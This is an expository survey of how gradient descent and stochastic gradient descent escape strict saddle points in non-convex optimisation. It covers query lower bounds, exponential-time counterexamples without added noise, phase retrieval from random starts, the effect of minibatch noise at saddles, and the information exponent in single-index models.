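The lower bound of order log d does not apply to methods that can query the whole Hessian. On a quadratic loss, a single Hessian query reveals M, and the algorithm can then compute the top eigenvector without further queries. However, the Hessian has d² entries, and Adil, Bullins and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing Gradient and Hessian Queries in Non-Convex Optimization* that approximating it by differences of gradients takes about 2d gradient queries.

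On general losses, Newton's method with cubic regularisation, which adds a cubic penalty to the local quadratic model, reaches a gradient of norm ε in a number of Hessian queries of order

Q = √ρ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε^(3/2).

This number does not depend on d, and the method also avoids strict saddles. But Dragomir and colleagues point out that trust-region methods and cubic regularisation require solving the subproblem exactly, which takes a lot of computation in high dimension. For a trust-region method, it can take d Hessian-vector products per iteration.

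An algorithm may also mix the two kinds of query. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Hessian Query Tradeoffs*, proved that with at most h Hessian queries, every randomised method needs at least on the order of

min{Qd^(1/3), Q^(3/2)/√(h + 1)}

gradient queries to reach a small gradient. The result holds for large Q, for h between 1 and a constant fraction of Q, and for d at least of order log Q. Known algorithms match it. With Q and d both equal to a million and constants omitted, the first term is 10⁸. Hessian queries start to reduce the number of gradients only beyond about a hundred of them, and 10,000 reduce it to 10⁷.

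The factor d^(1/3) is far larger than log d, even though the goal here is only to reach a point with a small gradient. Wu and colleagues do not assume the bound ℓ on the Hessian's eigenvalues that the earlier sections use. The mild dependence on dimension in those sections therefore relies on ℓ staying bounded.

### Known structure and longer runs

The lower bound of order log d also assumes that the spike can point in any direction. If u lies in a known subspace of dimension k, the algorithm can start there with a squared overlap of about 1/k, and log k replaces log d.

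The bound also doesn't explain the higher powers of log d in the guarantees for whole runs, such as the (log d)⁴ of Jin and colleagues. It applies to a single eigenvector problem, and a run may meet many saddles. It leaves open whether every method needs a factor of log d at each saddle, or whether some method could need it only once, by reusing information from one saddle at later ones. In the first case log d would multiply the power of 1/ε in the bound for the whole run, as it does in Zhang and Li's result, and in the second it would only be added to it.

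Later lower bounds for second-order stationary points mostly concern the accuracy. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, gave nearly matching upper and lower bounds for methods that use noisy gradients and Hessians, and their lower bounds were new even without noise. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Complexity for Second-Order Stationary Point with Sample Reuse*, let the algorithm save random samples and evaluate their gradients and full Hessians as often as it likes. To reach gradient norm ε with no Hessian eigenvalue below −θ, it needs on the order of

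1/ε³ + 1/θ³

evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors include log d, so the result does not determine which power of log d is necessary.

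## Is added noise needed, or is a random starting point enough?

A random starting point is enough for gradient descent to avoid strict saddles eventually, but on some losses the time this takes grows exponentially with d. The guarantees in the earlier sections rely on added noise, and the adversary in the previous section defeats any method that uses no randomness. Plain gradient descent from random parameters falls between these cases because its only randomness is the starting point. On some problems it needs no more than that, and where it does, added noise not much larger than rounding errors removes the exponential delay.

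In this section, the escape time is the number of steps until the iterate leaves a set neighbourhood of the saddle.

### Almost no starting point leads to a strict saddle

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent with a step size below 1/ℓ converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero when the starting point is drawn from any distribution that has a density.

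On a quadratic loss this is easy to see. A run converges to the saddle only if its starting point has no component at all along any unstable direction. Such points form a flat subspace with fewer than d dimensions, which has zero volume. One of the paper's examples is not quadratic:

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

The function has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin. Only starting points on the x-axis lead to the saddle, and a random point in the plane has zero probability of lying on that line.

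For a general loss, the proof has two steps. The first uses the stable manifold theorem, which shows that near a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent never leaves the neighbourhood lie on a smooth surface. The surface's dimension is the number of Hessian eigenvalues that are zero or positive. This is at most d − 1, so the surface has zero volume.

The second step extends this to distant starting points. A run that converges to the saddle must land on the surface after some number k of steps, so its starting point is in the set we get by tracing the surface back k steps. We can trace back because no two points have the same successor. If distinct points x and y did, then x − y would equal η(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), whose length is at most ηℓ‖x − y‖ and therefore less than ‖x − y‖, a contradiction. The inverse of the update is also smooth, and a smooth map takes sets of zero volume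 to sets of zero volume. The union of the sets for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore also has zero volume.

Therefore, if all saddles are strict and there are only countably many, a run that converges ends at a local minimum with probability one. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that are not isolated and to losses without a global ℓ. When an eigenvalue repeats, the matrix loss from the first section needs both extensions because it has a continuum of saddles. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers several related algorithms, including mirror descent and block coordinate descent.

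In *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points*, Chen, Li and Li (2025) study a method that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at each step. This randomness cannot move an iterate off a saddle, because every partial derivative is zero there. They nevertheless prove that the combinations of starting point and coordinate sequence that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero, assuming the Hessian is bounded and has no zero eigenvalue at any strict saddle.

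### Why this gives no time bound

All these theorems describe the limit of infinitely many steps. After any finite number of steps, the starting points that have not yet escaped still have positive volume. The theorems imply that this volume shrinks to zero, but they give no rate.

For a start close to a single quadratic saddle, the stuck region shrinks exponentially, which gives the logarithmic escape time. For a distant start, the region must also be traced back to the starting points, and each step back stretches it by 1/(1 − ηλ) along a direction with positive curvature λ. If ηλ = ½, tracing back thirty steps turns a slab of thickness 10⁻⁹ into one of thickness about 1. A stuck region that is negligible at the saddle can thus correspond to a large share of the starting points.

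*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a long slope that leads to a saddle. On the slope, the component along the saddle's unstable direction halves at every step. At the saddle it grows by 50% at every step, so each step on the slope adds about 1.7 steps to the escape. But the delay is exponentially long only if the run starts exponentially far away, which Du and colleagues dismiss as unnatural. Their main counterexample gets the same delay from nearby starting points by placing many saddles in a row.

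### Two saddles in a row

Take two coordinates, both starting between 0 and 1, and a loss made of three quadratic pieces:

- −½γx₁² + ½Lx₂² while x₁ and x₂ are below 1, with a saddle at (0, 0)
- ½L(x₁ − 2)² − ½γx₂² once x₁ has passed 1, with a saddle at (2, 0)
- ½L(x₁ − 2)² + ½L(x₂ − 2)² once x₂ has passed 1 too, with a minimum at (2, 2)

The upward curvature L is larger than the negative curvature γ. (Du and colleagues leave out the factors of ½, which doubles both curvatures but does not change their ratio.)

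At the first saddle, x₁ grows by a factor of 1 + ηγ per step while x₂ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηL. Suppose x₁ reaches 1 after t₁ steps. By then, x₂ has fallen to (1 − ηL)^t₁ times its starting value x₂(0). At the second saddle x₂ is the unstable coordinate, and it needs s further steps to reach 1, where

(1 + ηγ)ˢ (1 − ηL)^t₁ x₂(0) = 1.

We take logarithms and use ln(1 + ηγ) ≤ ηγ and ln(1 − ηL) ≤ −ηL, which gives

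s ≥ (L/γ)t₁ + (1/ηγ) ln(1/x₂(0)).

The last term is the ordinary logarithmic escape time. The first is the time needed to regrow what x₂ lost while it waited. Counted from the start of the run, the iterate therefore leaves the second saddle no earlier than step

t₁ + s ≥ ((L + γ)/γ) · t₁.

### A chain of d saddles

With d coordinates, the same construction gives d saddles that the run passes through in order. The unstable coordinate of each saddle shrinks during all the earlier escapes, so each saddle multiplies the total time by at least (L + γ)/γ.

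Du and colleagues join the quadratic pieces with polynomials so that the gradient and Hessian are continuous. They then reflect the function in every coordinate, which gives 2ᵈ minima, and extend it to the whole space. In the finished version, each neighbourhood extends to a distance of e ≈ 2.72 from its saddle along the unstable direction, so even the first escape takes at least one growth time, 1/(ηγ). For any start in the cube where all coordinates lie between −1 and 1, leaving the last saddle takes at least

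(1/ηγ) · ((L + γ)/γ)^(d−1) steps.

The paper sets L = e and γ = 1, which makes the multiplier about 3.72. In ten dimensions, gradient descent then needs at least 136,000 growth times, each at least one step long. This lower bound holds for every starting point in the cube, not only for unlucky draws. After rescaling, the result also covers Gaussian starting points.

Kicks prevent the delays from multiplying. However far the next unstable coordinate has shrunk, a kick of length R at the saddle restores it to about R/√d. Each escape then takes the usual logarithmic time, and the total is the sum of the d escape times. The table compares the two cases for L/γ = e, with the step size and kick length that Du and colleagues used in their simulations. The growth time is 5.4 steps and R is e/100. The last column counts only the time each coordinate needs to grow from R/√d to the edge of the neighbourhood.

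| Dimension d | Without noise, at least | With one kick per saddle, about |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,040 steps | 160 steps |
| 10 | 739,000 steps | 340 steps |
| 20 | 370 billion steps | 720 steps |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ steps | 4,100 steps |

Even with kicks, the total grows slightly faster than d, because the run has d saddles to leave.

The simulations used d = 5 and d = 10 and several values of L. Perturbed gradient descent reached the minimum sooner in every case. Each saddle appears as a flat stretch in the plots of the loss. Without noise, each stretch was longer than the last by a constant factor, which was larger for larger L. With noise, the stretches stayed about equally long. The simulations confirm the mechanism behind the exponential growth that the theorem proves, though two values of d are too few to establish the growth itself.

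### How far the counterexample reaches

The result rules out any general theorem that guarantees gradient descent polynomial time from a random start alone, under smoothness assumptions like those in the earlier sections. It is weaker evidence about the losses people minimise in practice, because Du and colleagues designed their function to prove the result.

Their theorem also lets the range of the loss and the constants ℓ and ρ grow polynomially with d, so its guarantee for perturbed gradient descent is polynomial in d, not polylogarithmic. This matters less than it may seem, because the curvature and its rate of change along the path of the runs depend only on L and γ. The constants can grow with d because of the extension to the whole space.

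A more serious limitation is that the minima lie outside the starting region. Their coordinates are all ±4e (about ±10.9), while every start has coordinates between −1 and 1. The paper argues that this is common in practice, because random starting points in high dimension concentrate in a thin shell that often does not contain the final solution. The team left open whether gradient descent can be equally slow when the minimum lies inside the starting region, but expected a similar construction to work.

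The construction also requires the loss to curve strongly upward along each later saddle's escape direction at all the earlier saddles. Otherwise, the coordinate along that direction would not shrink before the iterate reaches that saddle. In the matrix loss from the first section, by contrast, the leading eigenvector u₁ is an unstable direction at every saddle. One step of gradient descent multiplies the component along u_i by 1 − η‖x‖² + ημ_i, which is largest for i = 1. With a small step size, the component along u₁ therefore grows relative to all the others at every step, so the run has to make up the initial factor of √d only once.

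### Phase retrieval from a random start

Phase retrieval has a similar structure, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, proved that a random start is enough for it. The task is to recover a vector x* from m measurements y_i = (a_i·x*)², where the a_i are known vectors with independent Gaussian entries. The loss is

f(x) = (1/4m) Σ [(a_i·x)² − y_i]².

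Scale the problem so that x* has length 1, and start from a random vector of about the same length. Let α be the size of the iterate's component along x* and β the length of the rest. In the limit of infinitely many measurements, one step of gradient descent gives

α ← [1 + 3η(1 − α² − β²)]α

β ← [1 + η(1 − 3α² − 3β²)]β.

The saddles are the points with α = 0 and β = 1/√3. α starts at about 1/√d and β starts close to 1. β then falls towards 1/√3 while α barely changes. Once β is near 1/√3 and α is still small, the bracket for α is about 1 + 2η, so α grows exponentially. At η = 0.1, growing from 1/√d to 1 at this rate takes about 19 steps for d = 1,000 and 38 for d = 1,000,000. The bracket for α is always larger than the one for β, so the ratio α/β keeps rising, like the leading component in the matrix example.

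With finitely many measurements, the gradient deviates from this ideal, and the deviation along x* has to stay well below α, which starts at only 1/√d. Chen and colleagues show that it stays small enough if m is at least d times a power of log m. Proving this is hard because the algorithm reuses the same measurements at every step, so its iterates depend on them. The proof compares the original run with auxiliary runs that each leave out one measurement. Each auxiliary run does not depend on the measurement it omits, and it stays very close to the original run.

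With probability tending to 1 as d grows, gradient descent then reaches relative error ε in a number of steps of order

log d + log(1/ε).

In their simulations, with d from 100 to 1,000 and m = 10d, the error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps and then fell geometrically. Gradient descent reached five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

The general theorem for perturbed gradient descent gives a far weaker bound for the same problem. Chen and colleagues calculate that it is of order d³ + d log(1/ε), ignoring logarithmic factors, because ℓ and ρ both grow roughly in proportion to d. At d = 1,000, the first term alone is a billion. The bound is weaker because the general theorem has to allow for the worst curvature anywhere in the region, not because noise makes the problem harder. The specialised proof shows that the run stays where the curvature is mild.

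A random start also gives a logarithmic escape time for the two-neuron network of Li and colleagues. But each such result covers a single problem. In 2019, Chi and colleagues noted that theory for random starts was still missing for matrix completion and blind deconvolution, and they listed general conditions for fast convergence as a goal for future research.

### How little noise is enough

When no such proof is available, kicks are a safeguard that takes little computation, and they can be extremely small. Ma, Liang and Fattahi proved in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions* (2025) that perturbed gradient descent works with any kick radius R below a certain limit, whereas the target accuracy ε determines the radius in the 2017 theorem of Jin and colleagues.

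The new proof again compares two copies of a run, but it allows more steps for each escape and requires a smaller fall in the loss. The number of steps allowed grows in proportion to log(1/R), as the escape time does on a quadratic loss, where a kick a thousand times smaller lengthens the escape by only 6.9 growth times. The bound for a whole run gains a term proportional to (log(1/R))⁴, for the same reason that it contains (log d)⁴.

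One reason to use tiny kicks is that larger ones can spoil the solution. In an example of matrix sensing, Ma and colleagues recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of measurements by fitting a product XXᵀ. Ordinary perturbed gradient descent finds the matrix when X has three columns, but with a fourth, unnecessary column, it ends at a solution of higher rank with a large error. This happens because each kick also pushes the iterate in directions the true solution does not use. Smaller kicks keep this drift small, provided the gradient steps do not amplify it too much. The team proved that this condition holds for matrix sensing and checked it by simulation for several other problems.

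In their experiments, a noise radius of 10⁻¹⁵, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, was enough to escape saddles. With noise of that size, gradient descent would need about 220 steps per saddle in the ten-dimensional chain, or 2,200 in all, compared with at least 739,000 without noise.

Ma and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradient descent on a computer behaves much like their method, with rounding errors in place of kicks. But rounding errors are neither random nor equally large in every direction. They are roughly proportional to the size of the number being rounded, so a coordinate close to zero receives almost none. This matters for the chain of saddles, because each unstable coordinate is zero at its saddle. With the step size from the simulations and L/γ = e, the seventh coordinate would halve more than 3,800 times before it could start to grow. About 1,075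 halvings take a number from 1 to below the smallest value that double precision can represent. The coordinate would then be stored as zero and could no longer grow, so gradient descent would stay at that saddle permanently.

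## Can minibatch noise replace added noise?

Minibatch noise can move an iterate off a strict saddle as effectively as added noise can, if the minibatch noise has enough variance along the unstable direction. At some saddles of neural networks, it has no variance in that direction, and stochastic gradient descent can converge to the saddle even with a step size that would let ordinary gradient descent escape.

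Stochastic gradient descent follows the average gradient of a minibatch, a few randomly chosen training examples, instead of the gradient of the whole loss. The difference between the two gradients, called minibatch noise, averages to zero. Most people who train neural networks add no other noise.

In this section, the escape time is the number of steps until the component along the unstable direction reaches a fixed length S. The bounds for whole runs apply to the number of steps needed to reach a second-order stationary point, and the proof by Jin and colleagues defines escape as a decrease in the loss by a set amount.

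### Uneven noise that depends on the position

Perturbed gradient descent adds noise with the same variance in every direction and at every point, whereas the variance of minibatch noise depends on both the direction and the point. If a pixel is black in every training image, no example produces a gradient for the weights attached to that pixel, so the noise in those directions is zero. And where a model fits every example perfectly, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise is zero too.

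*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes extreme unevenness across directions as a defining feature of minibatch noise. It also reports an unsettled debate about whether this noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

At a quadratic saddle, only the noise along the unstable direction affects the escape. Let ω be its variance. In the earlier formula for noise at every step, this variance was r²/d. Putting ω in its place gives

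t ≈ (1/ηγ)[ln(S/√(ηω/2γ)) − ln|g|].

The dimension enters only through ω, so the term ½ ln d disappears if ω stays constant as d grows and returns if ω falls as 1/d. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) likewise attributes the dimension factors in escape theorems partly to the shape of the noise covariance. In its tests on synthetic strict saddles, a measure restricted to the directions of negative curvature predicted escape better than the total gradient norm.

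### Isotropic noise on top of minibatch noise

The safest method is to keep adding isotropic noise. Jin and colleagues analysed the update

x ← x − η(g + ξ),

where g is the minibatch gradient and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance r²/d in each coordinate. They assume that the length of the minibatch noise rarely exceeds a few times σ, but they do not assume anything about its direction. The number of steps to an ε-second-order stationary point is then the bound for exact gradients, of order ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε², multiplied by

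N = 1 + min{σ²/ε² + ℓ̃²/(ℓ√(ρε)), σ²d/ε²},

up to polylogarithmic factors. The constant ℓ̃ bounds how fast the gradient of a single example can change per unit of distance. If such a bound exists, the first expression in the minimum applies, and for small ε the run takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, with only a polylogarithmic dependence on d. If it does not, only the second expression remains, and the bound becomes d/ε⁴.

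With σ = ℓ = ρ = 1, ℓ̃ = 10, ε = 0.0001 and a million parameters, N is about 10⁸ in the first case and 10¹⁴ in the second. The second case arises in ordinary ReLU networks, where an example's gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off for that example, even if the average over all examples is smooth.

The proof shows where the factor d comes from. It again compares two copies of a run, but now both start at the same point. They share the minibatches and the added noise, except that its component along the unstable direction has opposite signs in the two copies. This difference drives the copies apart at the usual exponential rate. The proof has to show that the minibatch noise does not cancel the separation.

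Because the copies share each minibatch, only the difference between their minibatch noises matters. If each example's gradient changes by at most ℓ̃ per unit of distance, this difference is at most about 2ℓ̃ times the distance between the copies. Its sign varies at random, so over T steps it accumulates to only about ηℓ̃√T of the separation. An escape takes about 1/(η√(ρε)) steps, up to logarithmic factors, so this fraction stays small if η is well below √(ρε)/ℓ̃². The term ℓ̃²/(ℓ√(ρε)) in N keeps η this small.

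Without the bound ℓ̃, the two noises can differ by about σ no matter how close the copies are, and in the worst case the whole difference lies along the unstable direction. The added noise must then exceed σ in that direction. Because the added noise is isotropic, it must be this strong in every direction, so its total length r is about σ√d.

Noise of that length raises the loss by about ½ℓη²r² per step, while a gradient of norm ε lowers it by about ½ηε², so the loss falls only if η is below about ε²/(ℓr²). Multiplying r² by d therefore divides the step size by d, and the run takes d times as many steps. This step count is only an upper bound. Strong minibatch noise along the unstable direction would often speed up the escape, but the bound doesn't account for this because none of the proof's assumptions guarantee such noise.

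In this proof, each attempt to escape succeeds with probability about one third. With probability close to one, a failed attempt raises the loss by at most a tenth as much as a successful one lowers it, so the loss still falls on average.

### A minimum variance along the unstable direction

Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, dropped the added noise and assumed instead that the minibatch noise is never too weak where it is needed. Let v be the unit eigenvector for the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the current point, and let g_i be the gradient of a random example. Their condition is that at every point

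the average of (v·g_i)² is at least ω,

for some fixed ω > 0. At a stationary point this average is the variance of the noise along v. The condition places no demand on the other directions.

They first studied gradient descent with exact gradients in which a single stochastic gradient step replaces the random kick. It reaches a gradient norm of ε and a most negative eigenvalue no lower than −√ρ·ε^(2/5) in a number of steps of order 1/(ωε)², up to a logarithm of 1/(ωε). For stochastic gradient descent alone, the bound is of order

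1/(ω⁴ε¹⁰),

again up to logarithms, for an eigenvalue no lower than −√ρ·ε. The method is not quite the one people use in practice, because it takes a larger step at regular intervals to amplify the noise. Jin and colleagues restate the rate as 1/(ω⁴ε⁵), which corresponds to their weaker curvature threshold of √(ρε).

Neither bound contains d. This is consistent with Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound of order log d, because their bound does not assume any noise along the unstable direction. Under the condition of Daneshmand and colleagues, a fixed share of the noise points along v, so the first displacement along v does not shrink as d grows.

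Jin and colleagues object that ω in general shrinks with dimension as 1/d, as it does for isotropic noise of fixed total length. Substituting this into the restated rate gives d⁴/ε⁵, the same power of d as in the first analysis of noisy gradient descent. The objection to the theorem is fair, but d⁴ probably overstates the real delay. At a quadratic saddle, a variance of 1/d adds only ½ ln d growth times, and Daneshmand and colleagues expected that the dependence on ω could be much improved.

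They proved the condition for one class of models, which classify a data point z by the side of a plane on which it lies. The loss is the average of φ(x·z), where x holds the parameters and every z has length at most 1. Suppose that |φ″| is at most c|φ′|, which holds with c = 1 if φ is the sigmoid function. An example's gradient is φ′(x·z)z, and its Hessian is φ″(x·z)zzᵀ. If v has curvature −γ, then

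γ ≤ average of |φ″|(v·z)² ≤ c · average of |φ′||v·z| ≤ c√(average of (v·g_i)²).

The second inequality uses |v·z| ≤ 1. So the variance along v is at least γ²/c², whatever the dimension.

This result's guarantee on the noise depends on the curvature, which can depend on d. If the data points spread evenly over all d directions, the average of (v·z)² is at most 1/d. Both γ and the variance along v are then at most of order 1/d, and the guarantee γ²/c² is at most of order 1/d². The guarantee is useful when the data vary mainly in a few directions.

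For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Daneshmand and colleagues drew 30 random settings of the weights for each of several fully connected networks for the MNIST images. They measured the average of (v·g_i)² over the example gradients g_i, with v the direction of most negative curvature, and compared it with the value for isotropic noise after scaling all vectors to the same length. The isotropic value fell as 1/d. The value for the example gradients stayed substantial when the researchers added neurons to a single hidden layer or added more layers of ten neurons, and it was larger along directions with stronger negative curvature.

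These measurements support a variance that does not fall with d, but they were taken at random weights rather than at saddles reached in training. Away from a stationary point, the average of (v·g_i)² is the noise variance along v plus the square of the full gradient's component along v.

In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) describes a case in which minibatch noise seems to have been too weak. When some classes were rare in the training data and their examples received extra weight, the networks settled at points where the loss on the rare classes still had negative curvature. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes its gradient at a nearby point with higher loss, improved performance on those classes. Rangwani attributes this to its enlarging the gradient's component along negative curvature. But the algorithm was minimising the total loss, of which the loss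 on the rare classes is only a part, so these points need not be saddles of the total loss.

### Saddles where the noise vanishes

At some saddles, minibatch noise has exactly zero variance along the unstable direction. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls these Type-II saddles. At these saddles, no example's gradient has a component along the directions of zero or negative curvature.

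The smallest example is a network with two weights, u and w, that predicts uwx for an input x. With target y and loss ½(uwx − y)², an example's loss near u = w = 0 is approximately a constant minus xy·uw, and its gradient is approximately (−xy·w, −xy·u). If the average of xy is positive, the origin is a strict saddle of the full loss, and u = w is the unstable direction. Every example's gradient is zero at the origin, so no choice of minibatch moves an iterate that is exactly there.

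Symmetry creates many more such saddles. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every example gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. These points form a flat set in parameter space, and minibatch noise cannot move an iterate off it. Saddles on this set whose unstable directions lead away from it are therefore of the vanishing-noise type.

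A random starting point avoids these sets, but the noise is still weak near them. To first order it is proportional to the distance from the saddle, so it multiplies the displacement instead of adding to it. Along a single direction, one step is

v ← (1 − ηh)v,

where h is the curvature of the current minibatch's loss and varies from step to step. Its average is −γ.

### Growth on average and decay in practice

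Suppose that in the two-weight network, xy is 0.8 for half of the examples and −0.6 for the other half, and that each minibatch contains one example. Then γ, the average of xy, is 0.1. One step multiplies u + w by 1 + η·xy. With exact gradients and η = 1, every step multiplies it by 1.1, so gradient descent leaves the saddle at the usual exponential rate.

With minibatches, the factor is 1.8 or 0.4 with equal chance. Its mean is still 1.1, so the expected value of u + w grows by 10% per step. But a typical path has about as many upward steps as downward ones, and one of each multiplies u + w by 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, so u + w typically shrinks by about 15% per step (√0.72 ≈ 0.85).

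After 100 steps, the expected value is about 14,000 times the starting value, while the median path has shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of its starting value. Only 1.8% of paths are above their starting value. About half of the expected value comes from paths with at least 82 upward steps. Only about three paths in 100 billion have that many, so a simulation with a million runs would almost certainly miss them. The difference u − w also shrinks, since its factors are 0.2 and 1.6, so both weights go to zero.

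The Lyapunov exponent measures this typical growth. In one dimension it is the average logarithm of the factor,

Λ = average of ln|1 − ηh|.

By the law of large numbers, ln|v| changes by an average of about Λ per step over a long run. In the example, Λ is ½ ln 0.72 ≈ −0.16. Ziyin and colleagues show that the displacement converges to zero in probability exactly when Λ is negative. With many directions, the steps multiply the displacement by random matrices, and Λ becomes the largest long-run growth rate over all starting directions. As long as the linear approximation holds, the saddle attracts every nearby start when Λ < 0 but not when Λ > 0.

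They also prove that the mean distance from a saddle goes to zero only for a zero-volume set of starting points. An analysis based on averages would therefore miss the attraction.

For small steps, expanding the logarithm gives Λ ≈ ηγ − ½η²·(average of h²), so the saddle attracts when

η > 2γ/(average of h²).

In the example, the average of h² is 0.5, this threshold is 0.4, and the exact threshold is 0.417. The next table gives the change in u + w at four step sizes.

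| Step size η | The two factors | Average change per step | Typical change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 and 0.88 | +2% | +1.0% |
| 0.4 | 1.32 and 0.76 | +4% | +0.2% |
| 1 | 1.8 and 0.4 | +10% | −15% |
| 3 | 3.4 and −0.8 | +30% | +65% |

A larger step speeds up the escape only until η is about 0.2. For η between 0.417 and about 1.84, both u + w and u − w shrink on a typical path, so the saddle attracts. Above 1.84 the saddle repels again, because the steps are so large that u − w grows and the iterate moves far away. Larger minibatches also help the iterate escape. With ten examples per minibatch and η = 1, the average of h² falls to 0.059, and the distance from the saddle grows by nearly 8% per step on a typical path.

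If Λ is positive, the escape time still grows only logarithmically with d. Escape takes about (1/Λ)[ln(S/r₀) + ½ ln d] steps from a random start at distance r₀, so the noise only lengthens the growth time. If Λ is negative, extra steps hardly help. At η = 1 in the example, the average of |u + w|^0.6 stays constant from one step to the next, because 1.8^0.6 and 0.4^0.6 average almost exactly 1. The chance that the component ever grows by a factor of K is therefore at most K^(−0.6). For growth by a factor of √d, the chance is at most 1.6% with a million parameters and 0.03% with a trillion.

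*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind for a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent. If some positive power of the distance to a symmetric set does not grow on average, the chance of leaving a neighbourhood of that set is at most the ratio of the starting distance to the neighbourhood's radius, raised to the same power. The paper also gives conditions under which the argument holds for Adam and AdamW, which most large-scale training uses.

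Their analysis also limits how far the two-weight example generalises. If the noise is equally strong in all k directions leading away from the set, noise alone can trap the iterate only when k = 1. With more directions, random sideways movements increase the distance from the set, and the loss itself or weight decay has to pull the iterate back towards it. The two-weight network has two such directions, but the noise at any given point lies along a single line.

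In experiments by Ziyin and colleagues, ReLU networks immediately began to leave saddles where noise was present, but began to leave a symmetry saddle only after a long delay. The researchers also trained a ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, while randomly changing some of the labels. The number of weights that ended near zero depended on the step size and the label noise much as the theory predicts. Sparse weights are indirect evidence, though, since other effects can shrink weights too.

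The algorithm of Jin and colleagues avoids this problem when ℓ̃ is finite. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its step size is below √(ρε)/ℓ̃². Since γ is at least √(ρε) and |h| is at most ℓ̃, the step size is below 2γ/(average of h²), so the saddle does not attract the iterates. The added noise then provides the first displacement, which minibatch noise alone cannot provide at the saddle.

### What recent measurements cover

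Much recent work examines how the covariance of minibatch noise relates to the Hessian. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, measured both in single layers of small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the leading Hessian eigenvectors, the noise variance was close to a power of the curvature, with an exponent near 1 for squared error and between about 1.1 and 1.5 for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

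They explain this by showing that the noise covariance reflects the average squared Hessian of the individual examples, while the curvature reflects their average Hessian. However, the fits cover only the top 200 to 1,500 directions of each layer, mostly at the end of training, and the proof that the exponent lies between 1 and 2 assumes that no example's Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. We therefore cannot use the power law to determine how strong the noise is along an unstable direction.

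Two other papers leave the same gap. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compares the covariance and the Hessian in a two-layer Transformer, but only for the five leading eigenvectors and those ranked 180th to 200th. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) studies escape with Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, in simulations where the noise variance along the negative curvature is set to 100 or 10,000 times the background. Because this alignment is built into the simulations, they are not evidence that real minibatch noise has it.

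*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) examines a more relevant case, a training plateau where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue 500 to 1,000 times smaller in magnitude than the dominant curvature. Noise seemed to prolong the plateau by making it harder for the optimiser to line up with the escape direction. The study leaves measuring the noise along the Hessian's eigenvectors during the plateau to future work.

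Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, also found that noise can slow training. Their networks multiply the input by several weight matrices and learn one feature after another, passing close to a saddle before each. The noise along a feature peaked while the network was learning it and, with exact labels, fell to zero afterwards. A six-layer network learned the features in the same order with minibatch noise as with exact gradients, but took longer to learn each one.

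## How many training examples does an escape cost?

An escape that lasts about log d growth times can still use on the order of d log d training examples. If every step uses one fresh example, noise limits the step size to about 1/d, so each growth time takes about d steps. At degenerate saddles, the number of examples grows as a higher power of d.

The standard test case is recovering a hidden direction from labeled examples. Each input a has d independent standard Gaussian entries, and its label is y = φ(a·u), where φ is a known function and u is an unknown unit vector. The learner keeps a unit vector x as its estimate of u. At every step it receives a new example, takes a gradient step on the loss ½(φ(a·x) − y)², rescales x to length 1 and discards the example. This is one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step.

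The overlap m = x·u measures progress. Its size is about 1/√d at a random start and 1 at the solution. In this section, the escape time is the number of steps until the overlap reaches a fixed value, such as 0.5.

### The information exponent

The expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the inputs, depends on x only through m. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, classify such problems by the information exponent k, the order of the first non-zero term after the constant in the expansion of the expected loss in powers of m.

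| φ(z) | Expected loss | k | Points with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 15 − 9m − 6m³ | 1 | not stationary |
| z² | 2 − 2m² | 2 | strict saddles |
| z³ − 3z | 6 − 6m³ | 3 | degenerate saddles |

For k = 1, the loss slopes towards u at m = 0, so there is no saddle to escape. For φ(z) = z², the curvature at m = 0 is −4 towards u and zero in every other direction. For k ≥ 3, the curvature at m = 0 is zero in every direction.

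Many common choices of φ, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid, have k = 1. Phase retrieval and estimating a leading principal component from a stream of data both have k = 2. A small change in φ can change k. For example, subtracting 3z from z³ removes the linear term of the expected loss and raises k from 1 to 3.

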